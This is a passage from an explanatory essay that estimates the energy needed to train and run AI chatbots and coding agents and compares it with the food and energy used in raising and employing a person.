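Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, which is a little over two hours of growing up for each hour the person later works. If someone spends five minutes answering a question, that answer's share of the energy used in raising them is about 18 Wh, not counting the energy they use during those five minutes.

The wider boundaries raise the hourly figure in proportion. The world average of 405 MWh comes to about 5 kWh per working hour, and the American 1,500 MWh to about 19 kWh. The figure also depends on which hours are counted. For a woman who spends half her career at home with her children and so has only 40,000 paid hours, the same childhood food comes to 425 Wh per paid hour. Dividing by paid hours is also odd, since people use what they learned as children all day. Spread over every waking hour between twenty and eighty, about 350,000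 hours, the same food comes to just under 50 Wh an hour.

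## How much energy it takes to train an AI model

The energy used to train a model is harder to find out than the energy in a child's food, because companies seldom publish it. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, note that the developers of several recent leading models have disclosed neither the energy nor the full amount of computation. Outsiders can still make an estimate, because training consists of arithmetic and the amount of arithmetic determines how long the chips must run:

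chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × overhead

A *chip-hour* is one chip running for one hour. *Utilisation* is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is less than one because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. *Overhead* covers the rest of the server, the network equipment, the cooling and the losses in converting power.

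### A run of 10^26 operations

California's law on advanced AI uses 10^26 operations as a threshold, so this is a convenient size for an example. Suppose a company does the training on H100s, the chips that Nvidia introduced for data centres in 2022:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip | 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Maximum power of one chip | 700 W |
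| Average draw as a share of the maximum | 75% |
| Multiplier for servers and network | 2.03 |
| Multiplier for cooling and power conversion | 1.2 |

The peak speed comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The power figures are the ones that Epoch AI used to estimate the training energy of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The calculation is then

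10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

700 W × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 1.28 kW per chip

70 million hours × 1.28 kW ≈ 90 GWh.

Utilisation is the least certain of these assumptions. Denain and Wu use 15–35% for the main part of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 30% utilisation, the same run would take about 120 GWh.

Scaling up from a real training run gives a similar estimate. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 1.15 × 10^24 operations, and the run used 1.42 GWh. At that rate, 10^26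 operations would take about 120 GWh. The rest of this section uses 100 GWh as a round figure.

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt-hour. OpenAI had data centres with a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips in them, mostly from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, could do the work of 1.7 million H100s. That is about 1.1 kW of capacity for each H100's worth of computing, compared with 1.7 kW for an actual H100 at full power. The 90 GWh run would therefore take about 60 GWh on those chips. Some of them were older, so a data centre with only the newest chips should need less. Doing the arithmetic with less precise numbers can save more energy. Denain and Wu assume that a chip runs about 1.5 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would cut 60 GWh to about 40.

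### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Articles on the subject most often cite 1,287 MWh, or about 1.3 GWh, for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Bahi and colleagues still list that figure, along with 433 MWh for BLOOM, an open model of about the same size. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations on an older generation of chips. At the same energy per operation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 400 GWh, four times as much as on H100s.

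A common estimate for training GPT-4 (2023) is about 50 GWh. The blogger Andy Masley, in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, traces a similar range of 51–62 GWh to an analysis of leaked details, according to which OpenAI ran 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 (2025) took 310 GWh. It put the computing time at 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on xAI's vague public statements about how much it had scaled up.

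That estimate may be somewhat off. *Power & grid demand*, an anonymous web page that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists Grok 4 at 10^26.7 (about 5 × 10^26) operations. Doing that many in 246 million H100-hours would require utilisation of about 57%, which is high for a run of this size unless xAI used lower precision for some of it. The same list has GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 operations and its successor, GPT-5, at about 6 × 10^25. By the formula, GPT-5 would have taken about 60 GWh on H100s, so a newer model doesn't always take more energy to train.

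In December 2026 outsiders got a rare chance to check their estimates against a company's own numbers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point and attributed much of the recent progress to better methods rather than more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

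By the formula, most Claude models of 2026 each took less than about 100 GWh to train on H100-class chips, or less than about 60 GWh on newer ones. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks that some of them took less than a third of that. He also notes that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest Claude models may have taken more. The figure can't be applied directly to other companies, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors do. A leading recent model could plausibly have taken anywhere from about 50 to 300 GWh, and the lower half of that range looks more likely since Kaplan's statement.

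### Experiments, failed runs and chip manufacture

These figures cover only the *final run*, the computation that produces the model a company releases. Before that, researchers try out many smaller models, compare mixtures of data and abandon runs that go wrong. An estimate of the energy it took to make the model should include that work in its system boundary.

Morrison and colleagues measured the energy used to train Olmo 3. They recorded each chip's power draw more than once a second, then multiplied by 2.088 to allow for servers, cooling and other overhead. The final runs used 1.95 GWh, less than a sixth of the 12.3 GWh total. Their carbon figures imply that development used about 8.3 GWh and that generating artificial training text on a separate supercomputer used another 2 GWh.

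Development accounted for 82.2% of the hours that chips spent on training. The team's earlier study had found about 50%, but it concentrated on *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The difference comes largely from *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Each stage requires its own experiments, which used more than 91% of the chip-hours in every stage after pretraining.

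Post-training also takes much more energy for models that reason at length before answering. Post-training the large reasoning version of Olmo 3 took 98 MWh, 17 times as much as for the version that answers directly. Most of that went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and producing them took 87% of the energy used in this stage. Much of a reasoning model's post-training is therefore the same kind of computation as answering questions. Training the base model that both versions share took far more energy, 1,515 MWh.

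Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards, but company accounts show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final runs. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate of about $5 billion in total spending for 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each model's final run from its number of operations, using the chip-hours formula and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each period of spending with the models released a quarter later.

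| Company | Final runs as a share of research computing | Total research computing ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | about 10 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | about 8 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | about 4 |

These are shares of money, and energy could differ, because a rented chip costs the same when it is idle but draws less power. For Olmo 3 that made little difference, as development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy. A more serious problem is that a company's research budget also pays for models it never releases and for ideas it will use for years, so attributing all of it to this year's models overstates what they took to make. Multiplying the final run's energy by five is a reasonable compromise, which turns 100 GWh into 500 GWh, with a range of about 400 to 1,000 GWh. Masley's multiplier of 2.2, from older work by Epoch AI, now looks too low.

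Making the chips also takes energy, but manufacturers don't publish how much, so Morrison and colleagues used rough estimates of carbon emissions, spread over a four-year working life for each chip. Manufacture accounted for 172 of the 4,251 tonnes of carbon dioxide for Olmo 3, or 4%. BLOOM's emissions roughly doubled, from 25 to 50 tonnes, when its developers included manufacturing and other overheads. That doesn't mean its energy use doubled, because BLOOM trained on very low-carbon electricity, which made emissions from everything else relatively large. On this evidence, chip manufacture adds much less than experiments do, though the true figure could be several times 4%.

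### Training runs measured in upbringings

Dividing by the 17 MWh of food in one upbringing gives the number of upbringings that equal each training run:

| | Electricity | Upbringings, counting food only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, final run | 1.3 GWh | 76 |
| Olmo 3, final runs | 1.95 GWh | 115 |
| Olmo 3, with development and data generation | 12.3 GWh | 720 |
| GPT-4, final run | 50 GWh | 2,900 |
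| 10^26 operations on newer chips | 60 GWh | 3,500 |
| 10^26 operations on H100s | 100 GWh | 5,900 |
| Grok 4, final run | 310 GWh | 18,000 |
| 10^26 operations on H100s, with research | 500 GWh | 29,000 |

It takes thousands of times as much energy to train a leading model as to "train a human", though Altman is right that the human also takes a lot. If the Outlook Business headline refers to one model and one person, it is wrong by a factor of several thousand.

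The table compares electricity with food energy, so the usual warning applies. Its last row also counts energy broadly for the model but narrowly for the person. A fairer comparison would count the fuel used to generate the electricity and the person's full share of national energy use. At the average power station's efficiency of 41%, generating 500 GWh of electricity takes about 1,200 GWh of fuel. That is the energy used to raise about 800 Americans at 1,500 MWh each, or about 8,000 Indians at 150 MWh each. Training the model still takes far more energy than raising a person, but the ratio for an American is 1/36 of the one in the table.

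### Training energy per query

OpenAI told the news site Axios in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or roughly 900 billion a year. The amortised energy of a 100 GWh training run over one year of queries is therefore

100 GWh ÷ 900 billion ≈ 0.11 Wh per query.

Training energy comes to about 0.55 Wh per answer when research is included. Epoch AI estimates that answering a typical query takes about 0.3 Wh. Counting only the final training run would therefore add about a third to the energy of each answer, and counting the research as well would nearly triple it. ChatGPT has grown since July 2025, which should lower both training figures. Masley puts its audience at 900 million people a week, and OpenAI has since counted 1.2 billion users, although others have questioned that count, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*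 (2026).

Another method doesn't require guessing the size of any one training run. In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Masley starts from an estimate that about 40% of the energy used for AI in the United States goes into training new models. If the other 60% goes into answering, each 0.3 Wh of answering comes with 0.2 Wh of training, for a total of 0.5 Wh. This is an average over the whole industry, including models that hardly anyone uses, so it may not fit ChatGPT, but it lies between the two results above. Training also seems to remain a large part of the business, since Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on it in 2025 out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI.

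### One model, hundreds of millions of users

A defender of AI could object that counting upbringings is misleading, because a person does one person's work and a model serves hundreds of millions of people. Masley makes a similar argument about carbon emissions. He collects more than twenty articles that compare a training run's emissions with those of cars, homes or individual people, and complains that none divides the training emissions by the number of users. He thinks training is more like manufacturing a popular product. By his estimate, training GPT-4 emitted 75 to 150 grams of carbon dioxide per weekly user, a little less than making one compact disc emits. Making a year's worth of iPhone 16s emitted about 12 million tonnes, about 800 times as much as training GPT-4.

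A 100 GWh training run spread over 900 million people comes to about 110 Wh each, roughly the energy in a banana. Including the energy used for research raises this to about five bananas per person.

Dividing the training energy among users is a good answer to anyone who thinks that using ChatGPT makes them responsible for a whole training run. It doesn't settle the comparison with upbringing, because most users ask ChatGPT only a few things a day, so it doesn't do a full person's work for each of them. Dividing by work is fairer. A 100 GWh run uses as much energy as 5,900 upbringings. At 80,000 hours per working life, those people would supply about 470 million hours of work. If each query saved someone one minute of work, 2.5 billion queries a day would save about 42 million hours daily, and the model would match those working lives in eleven days. If the energy used for research is included,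 it would take about eight weeks.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each query saves a minute. People ask ChatGPT many things they would not otherwise have looked up, and checking some of its answers takes more time than they save. If only one query in ten saves a minute, the model needs almost four months to catch up, or a year and a half if research is included.

That matters because models are often in use for only months before newer ones replace them, as Masley himself says, while a person can use an education for forty years. If a company replaces a model after six months and trains the next one from scratch, the 0.11 Wh per query becomes 0.22 Wh, and the 0.55 Wh becomes 1.1 Wh. Over a forty-year career, the company would train eighty such models. At 100 GWh each, they would take 8 TWh, as much energy as the food eaten during 470,000 upbringings.

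The objection is weaker if the next model doesn't start from scratch. Companies can keep a pretrained base and repeat only the later stages, and the post-training of the large Olmo 3 reasoning model took 6% as much energy as its base. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same score on a measure of pretraining, while their scores on tests of ability rose. One would expect this if Anthropic had improved them mainly through post-training. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes extend the pretraining of existing models instead of starting over. Some of the research also carries over to later models.

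Frequent replacement therefore raises the training energy per query, perhaps to twice what it would be over a full year of use, but it is still around a watt-hour or less for a model that answers hundreds of billions of queries. It can be much higher for a model with few users. At 100 million queries a day, a training run the size of Grok 4's would add 8.5 Wh to each query over a year, not counting research. Olmo 3, which exists mainly for research, would need to answer about 41 billion queries to bring its 12.3 GWh down to 0.3 Wh per query.

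Masley estimates that ChatGPT's audience grew five- to ninefold after GPT-4 while the cost of training rose four- to sixfold, so the training cost per user stayed roughly level or fell. He also says that training costs for leading models rise about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow ninefold in two and a half years, and an audience of 900 million can grow at most ninefold before it includes everyone alive. More efficient chips would slow the growth in energy use, and people may each send more queries, which would spread the training energy over more use. Masley expects that each user's share of training could eventually be like buying a piece of computer hardware rather than a compact disc, and thinks the more capable models would be worth it.

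## How much energy a chatbot uses to answer a question

Answering an ordinary chat message in 2025 took about 0.3 Wh, close to the 0.34 Wh that Altman gave for ChatGPT. A question that requires long reasoning takes at least ten times as much, and a coding agent's task may take hundreds of times as much.

### What determines the energy of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips do about two operations for every *active parameter*, meaning every parameter that the model uses for that token. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which saves energy.) In February 2025 Epoch AI used this rule to estimate the energy of a query to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It had to guess the model's size, and assumed 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words:

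500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 operations.

An H100 running at its top speed would need 0.1 seconds for this. Utilisation is lower in inference than in training, and Epoch AI assumed 10%, which makes it one second. A chip with its share of the server and the cooling can draw 1,500 W, and Epoch AI took 70% of that as typical:

1,500 W × 0.7 × 1 second ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.3 Wh.

An answer twice as long, or a model with twice as many active parameters, would take about twice the energy. The rule for parameters is only approximate, because the chips still have to hold the parameters that a model isn't using. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that chips used to run 46 open models. One model that used all of its 32 billion parameters took 3.56 times as much energy per token as a model that used 3 billion of its 30 billion.

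The number of people sharing a chip matters even more. A chip can work on many users' answers together, in a *batch*, so that each time it reads the model's parameters from memory, it uses them for every answer in the batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from one request at a time to 64 on a single H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. A researcher who runs a model alone on a powerful machine can therefore measure dozens of times more energy per token than a busy company would.

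Processing the question also takes energy, though very little when someone has typed it by hand. Epoch AI estimated that a query with a 10,000-token document attached would take about 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens, around 200 pages, almost 40 Wh. Chung and colleagues found that, at matched speeds, Nvidia's newer B200 chip used less energy than the H100 in 88% of their comparisons running language models, with a median saving of 35%.

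### Four estimates that nearly agree

Google and a team at Microsoft have both published energy figures and explained how they calculated them. Google's figures are in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft team's are in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), which the energy journal Joule published in 2026.

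| Source | Energy per query | Kind of average | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | "Average", not explained | None given |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Median | Measurement of Google's own machines |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | One typical query | Calculation from operations and chip power |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Median | Simulation based on measured chip speeds |

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the power drawn by the machines that served its Gemini assistant in May 2025 and divided the energy by the number of text prompts, which gave 0.24 Wh per prompt. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, spare machines kept ready for surges in demand 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, outside networks and the user's phone. When they counted only the chips, and only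 in Google's most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh, less than half as much.

Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is unusual because it is one model's average. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Much heavier use of the models ranked above it would not change the figure, as long as the same model still served the middle prompt.

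The Microsoft team had no access to a commercial model's internals, so they simulated three large open models. They drew 10,000 combinations of answer length, power draw and cooling overhead, and used published measurements of how many tokens per second a busy H100 server can produce. With a median answer of 300 tokens, half of the simulated queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Microsoft has an interest in a low estimate, but others can inspect the team's method, and the results mostly match outside measurements of the same models.

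*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to a common boundary. Five of them, including the four above, describe a default chatbot or a typical large commercial deployment, and range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. These agree closely, but three of the five are calculations by outsiders, and Epoch AI and the Microsoft team both assumed H100s running at about 70% of full power. Google's measurement, the lowest of the five, is better evidence because it doesn't rely on those assumptions. For a short text question in 2025, 0.3 Wh is probably right to within a factor of two.

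*What you need to know about AI energy use*, a more recent guide from Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026), estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh. This estimate is higher because it covers more, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### Why the older figure of 3 Wh was too high

For two years the usual figure was about 3 Wh per query, from a 2023 commentary by the researcher Alex de Vries. People often repeated it as "ten Google searches", based on the 0.3 Wh per search that Google published in 2009. De Vries relied on an analyst's estimate that assumed 2,000 tokens of output per query, or about 1,500 words, far more than most chatbot answers contain. The estimate also assumed a model with 175 billion active parameters running on an older chip, the A100, and de Vries assumed the servers drew maximum power. Under Epoch AI's formula, an answer four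 times as long and a model 1.75 times as large are enough to raise energy use sevenfold.

Other high figures came from measurements of machines that served one user at a time instead of batching requests from many users. Researchers who ran the open model BLOOM this way in 2022 measured about 4 Wh per query. A public benchmark that also doesn't use batching implies about 1 Wh per query for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, while a test under realistic conditions implies 0.05 Wh for it. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that such estimates are 4 to 20 times too high for a large commercial service.

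De Vries's older estimate may have been reasonable for some chatbots of its day. Google says the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of better models. That implies a median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above de Vries's estimate. The same may not hold for ChatGPT, for which nobody has published a comparable history.

### Questions that need long reasoning

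A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and the user may see little of them. The Microsoft team simulated such queries with a median of 5,000 tokens and estimated a median of 3.91 Wh per query, about 13 times their figure for ordinary chat. Half of the simulated queries used between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. For DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, the median was 10.6 Wh.

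This probably understates the difference. The simulation assumed that a server produces tokens at the same rate however long the answer gets, but the paper acknowledges that real servers slow down. In tests by Chung and colleagues, solving hard problems took about 10 times as many tokens as conversation but 25 times as much energy. A long answer takes up more of the chip's memory, so fewer users can share the chip and each token takes more energy. The same happened within a single model, Qwen 3 32B, which can answer with or without reasoning. With reasoning, the largest number of requests processed together fell from 512 to 128, and each response took 23 times as much energy.

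Only a few such queries are needed to change the total. If one query in ten is a long one, the medians give

0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 3.91 ≈ 0.67 Wh per query,

more than twice the figure for ordinary chat. The one long query accounts for nearly 60% of the energy used by all ten. Better chips, models and software could together cut energy per query by 8 to 20 times, in the Microsoft team's estimate, which would bring a long reasoning query back to about the level of an ordinary one in 2025.

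### What a typical query leaves out

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, show how far a median can be from the mean. They modelled six kinds of request on four designs for a large model:

| Kind of request | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh |
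| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh |
| All six kinds together | 0.30 Wh | 0.80 Wh |

The overall median is almost the same as the published figures, although Garland and Heneghan didn't adjust their model to match them. But the mean is 2.7 times the median, because the tenth of requests that used the most energy accounted for 58% of the total. The energy used by many queries is calculated by multiplying their number by the mean. Garland and Heneghan cite a Washington Post article that used a median to conclude that asking a chatbot 100 questions takes about as much energy as heating a burrito. By their model, 100 requests at the median would take 30 Wh, while 100 requests drawn from the full mix would take 80 Wh.

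Their mix of requests is an assumption, since no company publishes the real one. People who ask only short questions will have a lower mean. Hard problems don't explain the whole gap between mean and median, because the mean for general chat alone is nearly twice its median. The Microsoft study has a similar gap. It calculates that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each, which is more than double its median. Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for networks, spare servers and uneven demand. The rest arises because a minority of long answers raises the mean.

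### Coding agents

An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code may call its model dozens of times for one instruction, as it reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes. Each time, the model processes the whole history of the job. Companies store the results of earlier processing in a *cache*, so processing old text again takes less energy than the first time. Nobody outside the companies knows how much less, and estimates of an agent's energy use depend heavily on this saving.

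The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own Claude Code use in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were old text from the cache, and only 0.4% were output. Anthropic charges about a tenth as much for cached text as for new text, so Hausfather assumed that it also takes a tenth of the energy. He estimated a total of 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. He describes himself as a heavy user. The programmer Simon Couch had estimated 41 Wh for a typical session of many prompts, compared with 600 Wh for Hausfather's.

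*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, November 2026) shows how uncertain such numbers are. It applies two methods to records of one engineer's work with Claude Code over ten weeks, covering 994 prompts and almost a billion tokens. EcoLogits, a public calculator that ignores the text a model reads, gave about 10 kWh. The paper's own method, which counts the energy used to reread cached text, gave about 250 kWh. That is about 10 Wh or 250 Wh per prompt, and Hausfather's 150 Wh lies between them.

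The lower figure is almost certainly too low, since reading memory takes some energy. The higher one may be too high, because the team had tested their formula only on short requests, and they place their results at or toward the high end of what is plausible. Vartziotis and colleagues also estimate that starting a new conversation for each task would have cut the energy by up to 60%, because the agent would have had less old text to process.

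Researchers have measured the energy use of AI agents, but only with small open models. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports a 27-billion-parameter model fixing software bugs on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The server drew an average of 1,406 W (*Where Does the Energy Go?*, 2026), or about 23 Wh for every minute of work, and 44% of that went to parts other than the AI chips. It handled one task at a time, so the energy was not divided among several users. *AgentStop* (2026) measured a model with about 3 billion active parameters on a consumer device. A failed attempt at a coding task used about 3 Wh, nine times as much as a failed attempt to answer a question from the web. Commercial agents run much larger models but share their chips among many users, so neither result can be used as an estimate for them.

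### The iPhone comparison

A recent iPhone battery holds roughly 13 Wh. Under the versions of the claim that Goenka put to Altman, a query would therefore use about 13 Wh (one charge), 20 Wh (one and a half charges), or 130 Wh (ten charges, the older estimate).

| Request | Energy | iPhone charges |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.02 |
| Average ChatGPT query, according to Altman | 0.34 Wh | 0.03 |
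| De Vries's 2023 estimate | 3 Wh | 0.2 |
| Long reasoning query | 3.9 Wh | 0.3 |
| Long query to DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 Wh | 0.8 |
| Query with a 200-page document | 40 Wh | 3 |
| Prompt to a coding agent, Hausfather's estimate | 150 Wh | 12 |

Altman was right that an ordinary query uses far less than a full charge. By his own figure, one charge would cover 38 queries, and even the discredited estimate of 3 Wh per query is less than a quarter of a charge. In Garland and Heneghan's model, 99% of all requests use less than 8.6 Wh, but one in twenty deep problem-solving requests uses more than 20 Wh, about one and a half charges. A prompt to a coding agent could use ten charges or more.

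It is unclear exactly what Gates said. TechRound reports that Goenka was referring to an earlier interview with Gates. The American Bazaar gives a different account of his point, in which Gates argued that the human brain's efficiency proves AI can become more efficient too. If that is right, the drop from ten phone charges to one in Business Today's account may have illustrated how quickly AI was improving, and Goenka turned it into a complaint. Without Gates's own words, it isn't possible to tell what kind of query he meant.

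### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI's public figure comes from one sentence in Altman's essay. Altman didn't say whether OpenAI had measured or estimated it, whether "average" meant the mean or the median, which models it covered, or whether it included spare machines and cooling. Google's researchers complain that these omissions make it impossible to compare the figure with other estimates. It was still the only figure from OpenAI in Bahi's database in late 2026, when many people were using successors to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and giving whole jobs to agents.

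Google has disclosed much more about its method, but it has not published the mean, the length of the prompts or the mix of models. It chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is a sensible measure of a typical user's prompt, but it does not show how much those prompts add to the total. The French company Mistral has published the carbon emissions and water use of a typical response, but not its energy use. According to The Climate Brink, Anthropic has published no figures per prompt or per token. Bahi found no measurements from any company for its commercial agents or video generators.

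Whether Altman's 0.34 Wh is a mean or a median matters, because only a mean can be multiplied by the number of queries. If it is a mean, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025 used

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 0.85 GWh a day,

a steady draw of about 35 MW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of that year, more than fifty times as much. Training, research and spare capacity must account for a large part of the difference, and so must agents, video and the models that OpenAI runs for other companies' products. OpenAI has not said how much goes to each.

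## Whether a trained model uses less energy than a trained person

Altman's claim concerns one question at a time, so testing it doesn't require a breakdown of OpenAI's total. For an ordinary question, the model uses about 0.3 Wh. There is no such figure for a person, because a human body uses energy at a fairly steady rate whatever its owner is doing, and the energy of a human answer depends almost entirely on how long it takes. The useful number is therefore the *break-even time*, the time in which a person uses as much energy as the model uses on its answer:

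break-even time = energy per query ÷ the person's power.

### How quickly a person has to answer

An adult's brain runs on about 20 watts and the whole body on about 100. At Altman's own figure of 0.34 Wh per query, the break-even time is

0.34 Wh ÷ 20 W = 0.017 hours ≈ 61 seconds for the brain alone

0.34 Wh ÷ 100 W = 0.0034 hours ≈ 12 seconds for the whole body.

Someone who takes longer than that uses more energy than ChatGPT. A person at a desk also uses a computer, so the last column below includes 50 W for a laptop and monitor.

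| The model's job | Energy | Brain only (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) | Body and computer (150 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query | 0.34 Wh | 61 seconds | 12 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Long reasoning query | 4 Wh | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Prompt to a coding agent, Hausfather's estimate | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |

The whole body is the fairer choice, since Google's figure for a query also covers more than the AI chips.

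The time the whole human body takes to use as much energy as a model's answer is much less certain for long reasoning than for an ordinary query. For the middle half of the long queries that Oviedo and colleagues simulated, it ranges from 1.3 to 4.2 minutes. Bahi estimates that a reasoning answer uses 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh, which the body would use in 40 seconds to 20 minutes.

Altman left training and upbringing out of his test, but including them makes little difference for ChatGPT. Training and research add about 0.55 Wh to each query, and the food eaten in childhood adds about 210 Wh to each working hour. This changes the whole-body break-even time from 12 seconds to (0.34 + 0.55) ÷ (100 + 210) hours, or about 10 seconds. Counting the fuel used to produce the food and electricity has a larger effect. At 13 units of fuel per unit of an American's food and 2.4 per unit of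 electricity, the original 12 seconds falls to about two.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, made a similar comparison for single words. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a talking brain uses

20 W × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

A joule is one watt for one second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour (Wh). Twelve open models on recent Nvidia chips used clearly less energy per word than the brain of a person talking. Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is consistent with this, since it equals about 1,200 joules, or 3 joules per word for a 400-word answer. Talking is also the most favorable comparison for the brain. Someone writing 300 words an hour takes 12 seconds per word, and in that time the brain uses 240 joules and the whole body 1,200.

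Brains still perform more operations per joule than most AI chips. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations (signals passing from one nerve cell to another) per joule, while most of the 170 AI chips in a survey perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule. A model uses less energy per word partly because it performs far fewer operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 250 billion operations per word, while a brain performs at least 20 trillion in the third of a second it takes to say one, most of them for purposes other than talking.

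The other reason is batching. Olin-Ammentorp's simple formula for it comes to

energy per token = *m* + *k* ÷ *b*,

where *b* is the number of requests the chip handles together, *k* is the energy needed to load the model's parameters from memory, and *m* is the energy of each request's own computation. A brain is efficient with a batch of one, and it would easily beat a large model that served one person at a time.

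### Recalling a fact

In the Atlantic essay on Kritik Bakis, Matteo Wong rejects Altman's claim because the brain uses "significantly less" energy than even efficient frontier models on simple queries. Wong is right about facts that someone already knows. Naming the capital of Australia takes perhaps two seconds, during which the brain uses 0.011 Wh and the whole body 0.056 Wh. By Altman's figure, an average query uses 30 times as much energy as the brain and six times as much as the body.

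That comparison slightly overstates the model's energy use, because a short answer takes less energy than an average one. By Epoch AI's rule, a 50-token answer would take about 0.03 Wh, which is more than the brain uses to remember the fact but less than the whole body uses. But a person who spends 20 seconds typing the question and reading the reply uses 0.83 Wh in body and computer, fifteen times the energy of remembering. Wong mentions the laptops and smartphones that people use to prompt models, and this point is decisive when the person already knows the fact.

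Wong's statement is false for many questions that are simple for a model, however, because they take a person longer. A doctor needs two minutes to explain how vaccines work in 400 words at a normal speaking pace. The brain alone uses 0.67 Wh in that time, about twice ChatGPT's average per query. Wong's statement is true of questions that a person can give a good answer to within a minute, or within 12 seconds if the rest of the body's energy use is included.

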